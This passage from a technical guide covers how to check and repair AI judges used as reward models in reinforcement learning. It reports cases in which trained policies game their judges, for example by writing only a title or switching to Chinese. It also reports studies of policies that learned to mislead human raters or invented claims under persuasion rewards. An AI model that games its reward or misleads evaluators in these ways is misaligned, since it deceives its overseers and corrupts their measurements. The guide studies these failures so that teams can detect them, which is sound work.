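People then label a small sample from another policy. The *residual* of each output is its label *Y* minus the map's prediction from its score *S*. If the average residual is zero, the map still predicts the new policy's average quality correctly. With *n* labels, the test statistic is

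$$t=\frac{\text{average of }(Y-f(S))}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the residuals.

Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They fitted the map on responses from Llama 3.3 70B, then audited four other policies: a rerun of the same model, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model told to be unhelpful and confusing. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano. The "oracle" labels, which stand in for the truth, came from GPT-5, so the study tested whether a cheap model's scores still predict an expensive model's scores, not whether either model agrees with people.

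Three of the policies passed. The unhelpful one failed, with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means the map overestimated its quality. Landesberg and Narayan recommend not reporting an absolute score for a policy that fails unless the team fits a new map. They still consider the ranking valid because the unhelpful policy came last even with its overestimated score.

A shift of 0.31 is easy to detect. The paper recommends 50 to 200 labels for each policy or time period. If the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error with 100 labels would be 0.02, and the unhelpful policy's average residual would be about 15 standard errors from zero. A shift of 0.03 would go undetected about two times in three, so passing the audit means little unless the team also reports how large a shift it could have missed. These policies also hadn't been trained against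 the judge, and such training can make small biases grow. A separate test on coding problems did reveal a subtler failure. GPT-4o mini judged its own answers, with unit tests as the ground truth, and the average residual was −0.065.

The average residual can also be zero because errors cancel out. If the judge overrates long answers by 0.1 and underrates short ones by 0.1, a policy that writes equal numbers of both will pass. Landesberg and Narayan suggest also checking the residuals within ten bands. If the bands divide outputs by the judge's score, the highest-scoring band deserves the most attention for a policy in training.

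A policy can even fail the audit because it has improved. Suppose the judge keeps its sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7, but the new policy gets 80% of its outputs right instead of 50%. The judge passes 78% of them, so the map predicts a quality of

$$0.78\times 0.75+0.22\times 0.125=0.61$$

The true figure is 0.80, so the average residual is +0.19, even though the judge is just as accurate as before on both good and bad outputs. Landesberg and Narayan found this weakness in their own method. When they fitted the map on samples with 30% or 70% positive labels and applied it where the share was about 51%, its estimates were off by 0.14. Lee and colleagues' correction, which uses sensitivity and specificity, stayed nearly unbiased. After a failed audit, a team should therefore calculate sensitivity and specificity from the new labels before attributing the failure to the judge.

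### Netflix's weekly check

During Netflix's five-week online test of its explanations, Kong and colleagues spot-checked about 300 explanations each week, drawn from those the judge passed immediately, those it passed after a revision, and those the system dropped. They took extra examples from newer titles, where they thought the judge was most likely to make mistakes. The sampling plan stayed the same each week, so the weekly results were comparable, but without reweighting they don't show the judge's agreement across all explanations.

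At least three people labelled each explanation, and the majority verdict counted as the truth. Kong and colleagues then scored the judge and every individual rater against that majority. They used sensitivity, specificity and a measure of whether the judge rejected bad explanations for the same reason as people did. On each measure *M*, the judge had to reach

$$M(\text{judge})\ge \text{raters' average}-2\times\text{raters' standard deviation}$$

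Suppose three raters have specificities of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92. Their average is 0.90 and their standard deviation is 0.02, so the judge needs at least 0.86, which is two standard deviations below the average. This margin is meant to widen in weeks with more hard cases, because raters disagree more on those cases and the standard deviation grows.

However, a standard deviation calculated from three people is very unreliable. If the rater at 0.88 has a careless week and scores 0.70, the average falls to 0.84, the standard deviation rises to 0.12, and the judge needs only 0.60 to pass. A fixed minimum alongside the band would prevent one bad rater from making the check meaningless. A separate bias makes the check harder for the judge to pass, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority, which raises the raters' scores relative to the judge's.

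The judge stayed within the band on every measure in every weekly sample, including for new titles, so the check never triggered re-tuning. That's encouraging, but the samples cover only five weeks, and Kong and colleagues don't claim to know what would happen over a year.

Reading the explanations revealed problems that the measures didn't. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that shared genre tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every required criterion but were still confusing. Agreement stayed high because the judge had applied its criteria correctly, so the team had to change the guidelines. A spot check should therefore include a question that isn't in the rubric, such as whether the labeller would be happy to show the output to a user.

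### A judge that failed its first live check

Meta's results were much worse. Luo and Gao report *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) for two kinds of problem in customer conversations: mistakes by the AI agent and information the business had never supplied. At *J* = 0, the judge reports a problem equally often whether or not there is one.

| Check on live conversations | *J*, agent's mistakes | *J*, missing information |
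|---|---|---|
| First | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Last reported | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Human reviewers working alongside the judge, last reported | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The judge had been in production for over a year before the first of these checks, which showed that its verdicts on the agent's mistakes were no better than chance, even though every measure of its individual parts had looked acceptable. The system combines many narrow judges and reports a mistake by the agent if any relevant judge finds a problem, so small error rates can add up. If ten narrow judges each independently raise a false alarm on 5% of good conversations, the combined verdict is wrong on about 40% of them. A team should therefore check the final verdict it acts on as well as its parts.

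*J* is also the fraction of a real change in quality that appears in the judge's scores. With a *J* of 0.6, a true improvement of 10 points appears as 6 points, and with a *J* of zero it doesn't appear at all.

Luo and Gao can't tell which of their changes helped, because they revised the guidelines, the judges and the raters' training over the same period, and the sample changed too. Over a further ten weeks, almost all the readings for one agent they tracked were flat, and the judge lost about two fifths of its earlier gain on missing information.

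### When to check

A team can check the judge on a schedule, as training progresses, or after an event. Scheduled checks suit a deployed judge whose users and subject matter change gradually, as at Netflix, but repeated tests raise the risk of a false alarm. If a team runs a separate test at the 5% significance level on fresh labels every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Testing at the 0.1% level reduces that chance to about 5%, but detecting a fall from 85% to 75% then takes 216 labels a week instead of 91. A team would need fewer labels if it instead labeled a second, larger sample whenever a weekly test raised an alarm.

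During training, it is better to schedule checks by training progress than by date, because a policy can change more in a day than live traffic does in a month. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' runs with planted flaws, hacking began anywhere between step 68 and step 478, so one early check isn't enough. For runs like those, a check every 100 steps would catch most problems early. Step counts don't transfer well between runs with different learning rates, so KL divergence from the starting policy, or gains in the judge's score, are better measures for spacing the checks. The checkpoint that the team plans to release needs its own check, whatever the schedule.

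Some events should trigger an immediate check. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises re-validating a judge whenever the provider updates the model. Luo and Gao list more triggers, including changes to the product, the traffic, the guidelines, the judge prompt and the way people produce the reference labels. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes a formal review of a medical judge if people override more than 15% of its verdicts. A low override rate is only weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because people who can see the verdict tend to go along with it.

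Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, compared a fixed schedule with one triggered by errors. Their judge scored 500 turns of online-shopping conversations from 1 to 5, and the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. On the fixed schedule, an optimizer revised the judge prompt six times, at growing intervals. On the triggered one, it revised the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 or 50 turns reached 0.4 or 0.6 points. They tested four trigger settings with each of two optimizers:

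| Optimizer | Average error, fixed schedule | Average error, triggered |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, which rewrites the whole prompt | 0.59 | 0.49–0.54 |
| Rubric synthesis, which rewrites only the rubric | 0.53 | 0.47–0.56 |

Seven of the eight triggered settings matched or beat the fixed schedule. The most sensitive trigger, which used the short window and the low threshold, did best for both optimizers but revised the prompt more often.

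The comparison somewhat favours triggers. The researchers placed the change between scheduled revisions at turns 163 and 265, so the fixed schedule was bound to react late. Every turn also received an immediate human score, even under the fixed schedule. The experiment therefore tests when to revise a judge prompt if labels are plentiful. It doesn't show that a team can skip routine labelling and wait for a trigger, because the trigger depends on errors found through labelling.

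### When the human labels are wrong

All of these checks treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree, which limits how well any judge can score. Suppose each rater makes independent mistakes on 15% of outputs. Even a perfect judge then agrees with a single rater only 85% of the time. The same judge agrees with the majority of three such raters about 94% of the time, because the majority is wrong on only about 6% of outputs. A team that validated its judge against three raters and spot-checks it with one could therefore see a nine-point drop and wrongly conclude that the judge had gotten worse. It should keep the number of raters the same or correct for the change.

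Real disagreement between raters is often larger, and it varies with the type of request. The review of medical judges reports that physicians' agreement with each other on HealthBench has a macro-F1 of only 0.57 to 0.73, so a judge in that range may be doing about as well as the task allows. People also agreed with each other least on the covert requests in *SciIntBench*. If a policy's users start sending more requests like those, the judge's measured agreement with human labels will fall even if it makes no more mistakes than a careful person would. Reporting how often raters agree with each other on the same sample makes this visible.

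Human raters' standards also change. Netflix rewrote its guidelines when reviewers kept finding the same unlisted problem, and experts at Meta revised some of their reference labels after looking at disagreements. To tell a change in the raters from a change in the judge, a team can mix some outputs from earlier rounds into each new batch without telling raters which ones they are. If raters now fail outputs they used to pass, their standard has become stricter. Meta tests its raters every two weeks on conversations with established labels, and has reassigned reviewers more than 70 times as a result. It also hides such conversations in the ordinary work queue.

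Perfect agreement among people can also be a warning sign. Late in Luo and Gao's study, the reviewers' labels matched the auditors' on every measure. Luo and Gao concluded that they could no longer measure the reviewers' accuracy, and they advise against reporting it as perfect.

The most worrying possibility is that a policy learns to persuade the raters as well as the judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) seemed to show this happening in ordinary training. They trained a small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using a reward model that imitated human ratings. People then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Training barely changed the model's accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people approved from 41% to 65%. In a programming task, approval of wrong programs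 rose by 18 percentage points.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the experiment's code. The code cut the stories so short that the policy's input lacked the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. It also left the stories out of the reward model's input entirely. When they fixed these problems in one of the story experiments and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the study with human raters, and they still think training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

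The original result is therefore poor evidence about normal training, but the bugs suggest when to worry. Neither the policy nor the reward model had access to the facts, so training could reward only a convincing argument. Training a policy with a judge that grades summaries without seeing the original documents creates a similar problem.

Rewarding persuasion directly produces false claims. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), the reward depended only on how far the policy shifted a listener's belief. In one setting with a stubborn listener, the policy invented about one claim per game at first and more than six within 100 training steps. Most judges don't reward persuasion so explicitly, but a judge that can't check facts may still reward it.

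A persuasive policy is especially dangerous for a spot check because it can make the judge and the labeller agree when both are wrong. If both believe an invented quotation, their verdicts match, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't help. Labellers need the source documents and enough time to use them. Some of the outputs they see should contain errors that an expert has already confirmed. Those outputs should come from the current policy, since an older policy's mistakes may be easier to spot. If labellers catch fewer of the confirmed errors than they used to, high agreement between them and the judge is no longer evidence that the judge is right.

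## What to do when the judge fails a check

When a judge fails a check, the team can correct the scores it reports, limit how far the policy trains on the judge, revise the judge prompt, or move to a stronger judge. Each option usually takes more time or money than the one before, and each suits a different failure. If the anchors' scores have moved, the judge changed, and going back to the old model or prompt may be enough. If the anchors' scores are stable but fresh labels show more disagreement with the judge, the judge is probably making more mistakes on the policy's current outputs. The team should pause any training that uses the judge while people read the disagreements, because every further step rewards the same mistakes.

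### Correcting the reported number

If the judge only measures the policy, the team may be able to keep it and correct its pass rate. The formula used earlier to compare an old and a new judge, which Lee and colleagues take from a 1978 method for imperfect medical tests, gives the true share *b* of good outputs:

$$b=\frac{\text{pass rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

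With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a pass rate of 60% means that 50% of the outputs are good.

The correction fails if the error rates are out of date. Suppose the policy learns to write bad outputs that are harder to catch, so specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.4 while half the outputs are still good. The judge now passes 90% of the good outputs and 60% of the bad ones, or 75% overall. A team that still uses the old specificity calculates (0.75 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, which is also 75%. The two figures match only because the formula leaves a pass rate of 75% unchanged at these error rates, so the match isn't evidence that either is right. Although quality hasn't changed, the raw score has risen by 15 points and the corrected score by 25, because the correction divides any change in the pass rate by 0.6. With the new specificity, the formula gives the right answer, (0.75 + 0.4 − 1)/0.3,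 or 50%.

The team therefore needs fresh labels to update the error rates, and the result may still be imprecise. Let *p* be the sensitivity, *q* the specificity, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> the numbers of good and bad outputs that people labelled. If the judge grades a very large number of outputs, the standard error of the corrected figure is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{(1-b)^2\,q(1-q)/m_0+b^2\,p(1-p)/m_1}}{p+q-1}$$

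With 100 labels of each kind, the standard error is 4.6 points at the old specificity and 9.6 at the new one. It would be 3.5 points if the team ignored the judge and had people label 200 random outputs.

Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 0.85 on both for the correction to beat using the same number of labels alone, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, but on an easier benchmark GPT-4.1-mini was. The correction is most useful when a team labels outputs once and relies on those labels for many later reports, but the error rates are then also most likely to go out of date. A team with fresh labels on current outputs can use prediction-powered inference instead.

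A judge can also be too inaccurate for the formula to correct its results. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was almost zero (−0.02) for the agent's mistakes in Meta's first live check.

Correcting the average can't repair a training reward either. Applied to single verdicts with the original error rates, the formula turns a pass into (1 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 1.17 and a fail into (0 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = −0.5. A bad output that wrongly passed gets 1.17, the same as a good output that passed. Because the formula only rescales and shifts the rewards, a method that standardizes them within each group learns the same thing as before. The error rates show how many verdicts are wrong, but repairing the reward requires knowing which ones. For the same reason, a gate would still let through the same bad outputs.

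### Stopping, going back and staying close

If the policy has begun to exploit the judge, the team can stop training or return to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy. This takes little effort if the team has been saving checkpoints. In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weak judge, going back from step 450 to step 200 would have recovered the quarter of the HealthBench improvement that the policy had lost. The team has to base the decision on something other than the training judge's score, such as fresh human labels, a reference judge or the self-internalization gap.

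Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint can lead a team to overestimate its quality. Suppose a team labels 100 outputs from each of five checkpoints, and 80% of the outputs are good at every one. By chance alone, the highest-scoring checkpoint will appear about 5 points better than it is, on average. Before reporting the quality of the checkpoint it picks, the team should label a new sample of that checkpoint's outputs.

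Stopping training also gives up any further improvement. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) found that their model for writing research reports still seemed to be improving after 1,900 training steps. Going back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't fix the judge's flaw, so if training resumes with the same judge, the policy may well learn to exploit that flaw again.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*. They trained a small model to write essays, which a 72-billion-parameter judge scored using a fixed prompt based on criteria from experts. The policy often wrote only a title, and the judge still frequently gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. Two more attempts also failed, but they used the same random seed, so they were not independent.

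A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy from moving too far from where it started. Training maximizes the judge's average reward minus *β* times the KL divergence, so a larger *β* keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The evidence for such penalties is mixed. Shao and colleagues found that a small penalty helped keep training stable, but they didn't report that it prevented reward hacking. Liu and colleagues' penalty didn't stop quality from falling under their non-reasoning judges. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty didn't raise the true quality their policies reached at a given KL divergence, so it worked much like stopping training early.

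The earlier example of a rare flaw, in which the judge always passes a bad kind of output that starts at 0.5% of the total, shows why the strength matters so much. Suppose the judge's other mistakes are random, so a good output earns 0.9 on average and an ordinary bad one 0.1. Weighting each output by *e*<sup>reward/*β*</sup> then gives the best possible policy under the penalty:

| Strength of penalty (*β*) | Judge's pass rate | Truly good outputs | Flawed kind |
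|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 68% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 97% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 93% | 7% |
| 0.02 | 96% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.01 | Nearly 100% | Less than 1% | Over 99% |

A penalty of *β* = 0.1 works very well, but 0.01 is useless. The judge's pass rate keeps rising as the penalty gets weaker, so a team that used the pass rate to choose *β* would pick the worst value in the table. The penalty discourages movement towards good outputs as much as movement towards flawed ones, so it can only give the team more time to find the flaw.

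### Revising the judge during training

If the policy has learned to exploit a gap in the criteria, the team can change the judge prompt and continue training. Teams were updating rewards during training before judge prompts existed. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing agents on people's comparisons and tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played endless rallies. Anthropic in 2022, and Meta with Llama 2 in 2023, collected human comparisons of their latest policies' outputs in roughly weekly rounds and retrained their reward models on them.

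People supplied the new information in those projects. In most of the newer methods, another language model rewrites the criteria. This is much cheaper, but it doesn't establish whether the new criteria are good.

Kim and colleagues call their method Meta Policy Optimization. A second model, the reviser, rewrote the judge prompt after every ten training batches, or 40 times in the essay-writing run. Each revision has three steps:

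1. The reviser reads the task, the current judge prompt, and a sample of outputs with the judge's scores. It looks for wrong scores, missing criteria and signs of reward hacking.
2. For each sampled output, it writes an improved rubric, with new or more detailed criteria, examples and a finer scoring scale.
3. It merges these rubrics into one judge prompt for the next batches.

GPT-4o then compared essays from the trained policies. The table gives Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The two columns come from separate tournaments, so only ratings in the same column can be compared.

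| Judge prompt used in training | 32B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 794 | 889 |
| Simple prompt, fixed | 984 | 1111 |
| Prompt tuned with GPT-4o, fixed | 970 | 1050 |
| Expert prompt, fixed | 1084 | 706 |
| Simple prompt, revised during training | 1168 | 1244 |

The revised prompt did best with both judges. It also beat a fixed prompt that researchers had refined by hand over more than 60 training runs. Policies in the revised runs still sometimes hacked the judge by writing only a title or answering in Chinese, but the reviser detected this and changed the prompt.

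GPT-4o's preferences are weak evidence of quality, but some of the other tests used human answers. On ethical dilemmas, the policy trained with revisions matched the community's verdict 68.6% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the one trained with the simple fixed prompt. The improvement in mathematics was smaller, from 48.8% to 50.4%. On summaries of bills, the revised prompt led to a closer match with human-written summaries, but GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with the prompt it had helped write.

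In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) revised the rubric for each request instead of using one prompt for the whole task. At every training step, the current policy and a comparison policy each write eight responses to a request. The comparison policy is either the starting policy or the one from the previous step. A language model compares the responses in eight pairs and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into weighted criteria. It then removes duplicates, which leaves about eight criteria. The judge grades the responses on these and the original human-written criteria.

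They give a formal reason to expect this to help. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum of many criteria, some of them missing from the rubric. Let *g*<sub>true</sub> be the direction in which training would push the policy if the rubric were complete, and *g*<sub>rubric</sub> the direction in which it actually pushes. Then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}}-g_{\text{rubric}}\rVert\le C\sum_{i\ \text{missing}}|w_i|$$

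where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of criterion *i* and *C* depends only on the policy. Adding a missing criterion shrinks the sum. But the argument assumes that the judge grades correctly and that the new criteria belong to true quality. An invented criterion with a large weight could make the direction worse.

The gain from online criteria is much smaller after adjusting for response length. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a language model compares responses with a baseline, the win rate rose from 46.4% with fixed human-written rubrics to 55.0% with online criteria. The length-adjusted score rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. The untrained policy had a length-adjusted score of 28.2%, so the fixed rubrics had not improved it. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

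Rezaei and colleagues checked candidate judges against human grades on 500 requests from each of their two datasets, but only for the original criteria. They did not measure how well the chosen judge applied the new criteria, which made up a large part of the reward.

DR Tulu added web search to this approach. Before training, the system searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the results. These criteria stay in place throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads several of the policy's responses and adds positive criteria, such as a relevant fact that one response discovered, and negative ones, such as a penalty for copying search results word for word. GPT-4.1 mini grades every response on each criterion. The system then deletes any added criterion on which all the responses scored the same and keeps those with the widest spread of scores, up to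 a limit.

In a small test on a single question, some responses unexpectedly contained Python code. GPT-4.1 added a criterion against it, and the code became rarer than under a fixed rubric. However, the system's rule of deleting criteria on which every response scores the same is risky. Once no response contains code, the system drops the criterion against it, and GPT-4.1 has to detect the code again if it comes back.

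Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 63.7. Because the baseline is the model before this training, the comparison doesn't show how much the changing rubrics contributed.

### Testing each revision before using it

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these approaches using the same policy, judge and training data. Its own method adds a test before each revision takes effect. Every five training steps, an AI designer reads recent outputs and their scores, looks for a failure and proposes several changes to the criteria, to how the judge scores them (for example, subtracting points for a specific fault) or to how the scores are combined.

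The system grades the same stored outputs with the current reward and each proposed one. It adopts a proposed reward only if that reward fixes the failure, leaves the scores of sound outputs unchanged, and still distinguishes between responses to the same request.

Three language models rated the quality of the final policies. The hacking rate is the share of outputs that showed patterns Li and colleagues listed before comparing the methods.

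| Reward used in training | Writing: quality | Writing: hacking | Roleplay: quality | Roleplay: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| One fixed rubric | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| DR Tulu's changing rubrics | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Rubrics from pairwise comparisons | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
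| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

Changing the criteria did not help much on its own. DR Tulu's method and the pairwise method reduced hacking in writing but not in roleplay, and neither produced better policies than the fixed rubrics. DR Tulu's method was designed for research with web search, so this may not be a fair test. EvoRS did much better in roleplay, but its lead in writing was only half a point.

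When Li and colleagues removed the option to reject every proposal, roleplay quality fell from 65.7 to 63.9. A policy they trained from the beginning with the final version of the evolved reward scored only 60.6, slightly below the untrained policy. A reward that works late in training may therefore suit only the policy at that stage, so a team shouldn't assume it can copy the final judge prompt from one run into the next.

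Projects other than *DeepSeek-V4* update different parts of the system. *RubricEM* (2026) adds to the judge's rubrics when new outputs reveal new ways to fail. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) retrains the judge on judgments that match whether the final answer was right. This ties the judge to an external standard, but it only works where a program can check the answer.

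*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* keeps a small judge fixed and trains a model to write rubrics that help the judge rank pairs of the policy model's own outputs. The method uses no human labels, so nothing in the loop would reveal if the rubrics drifted from what people want.

### A stronger judge or a panel

If the criteria are sound but the judge keeps misreading outputs, a stronger judge is the more direct solution, as it was for Mahmoud and colleagues. It doesn't have to be the largest model available. Before training, the team compared several candidates with their reference panel on medical criteria. GPT-5 agreed with the panel on 92.6% of them, gpt-oss-120b on 92.1% and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b on 90.4%. Qwen3-30B-A3B has more parameters than gpt-oss-20b but agreed on only 61.9% and wrongly gave credit on 37.1%.

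A bigger judge can also fail with a prompt that works for a smaller one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the expert prompt was the best fixed prompt with the 32B judge, but with the 72B judge it produced the policy that wrote only titles. A team should therefore test the new judge together with the prompt it will use.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that larger judges generally produced better policy models when the judges gave only a verdict. The pattern was less regular for judges trained with reinforcement learning to reason first. One hypothesis in the paper is that these judges learn reasoning that fits their training data but becomes unreliable as the policy model changes. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' results, in which reasoning judges trained only with reinforcement learning also led to hacking.

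A policy can score highly with a good judge and still produce a narrow range of outputs. In one of the study's runs, 94% of the outputs from the best verdict-only checkpoint began with the same line.

A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges wrongly passes 10% of bad outputs, independently of the others. A majority vote wrongly passes only 2.8%. Requiring all three to pass an output cuts that to 0.1%, but if each judge independently passes 90% of good outputs, the panel passes only 73% of them. If all three overrate the same kind of bad output, neither rule helps, and training will push the policy towards producing more of them. Using judges from different model families makes shared mistakes less likely. A panel of three roughly triples the number of judge calls.

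If a rubric rewards the wrong things, as Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics did, the team has to change the rubric, because neither a stronger judge nor a panel can fix it. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding penalties for false or irrelevant claims, but they didn't test this.

### What a moving reward costs

Once the judge changes during training, its scores are no longer comparable over time. Kim and colleagues' reviser added criteria and raised the maximum score, so part of the rise in reward came from the higher maximum. When they graded the same 1,000 essays with earlier and later prompts, the later prompts mostly gave lower scores as a share of the maximum. A real improvement in the policy could look like a decline. The team can avoid this by also grading outputs with one fixed judge that isn't used in training.

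Each revision also changes the scores on the anchor set, so the team has to measure a new baseline, or the revision itself will set off the alarm. As with any change of judge, the same version should grade all the responses in a group.

Frequent changes also require more computing. DR Tulu's training took 25 days, slowed by limits on how often it could call outside services. Most of Kim and colleagues' useful changes came in the first 5 to 10 of the 40 revisions, so revising on a fixed schedule can waste much of the effort. It may be better to revise when a check finds a new problem.

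### New labels for a revised judge

A revised judge can be worse than the one it replaces. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trained a model to improve both its answers and its judgments of them. The model's agreement with people when judging was 57.7% after one round of training, 66.6% after two, 63.4% after three and 63.0% after four. A team that always kept the newest version would have ended up with the fourth judge instead of the second.

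The team needs to test a revised prompt on labels that played no part in writing or choosing it. The engineer has fitted the revision to the labels that revealed the problem, so a good score on them doesn't show that the problem is fixed. Choosing the highest-scoring of many revisions also favours lucky ones. If ten revisions are all really 80% accurate and a team tests each on its own sample of 100 labels, the best will appear about 6 points better than it is. The bias is smaller when all ten share one sample and give mostly the same verdicts, but it doesn't disappear.

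Those labels should come from people, or at least from a source unrelated to the reviser. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that when human approval is used both to train a reward model and to evaluate the resulting policy, failures in training and evaluation tend to coincide. The same applies when one language model both writes the new criteria and evaluates them. A test on stored outputs, like the one in EvoRS, is a useful first filter, but it can miss mistakes the designer and judge share.

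The newly labeled examples of the flaw show whether the judge now catches it. If it rejects all 30, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 10% of such outputs. A newly labeled random sample of current outputs shows whether the revision has caused other errors. For example, a rule against invented citations might make the judge reject genuine ones.

If the revised judge passes the check, the result applies only to a policy that has not yet trained against that judge. Further training will favour whatever the new prompt overrates, so the team should take another sample soon after training resumes and compare it with the first. If the judge keeps failing on the same kind of request, it may be easier to leave those requests out of training or have people grade them.
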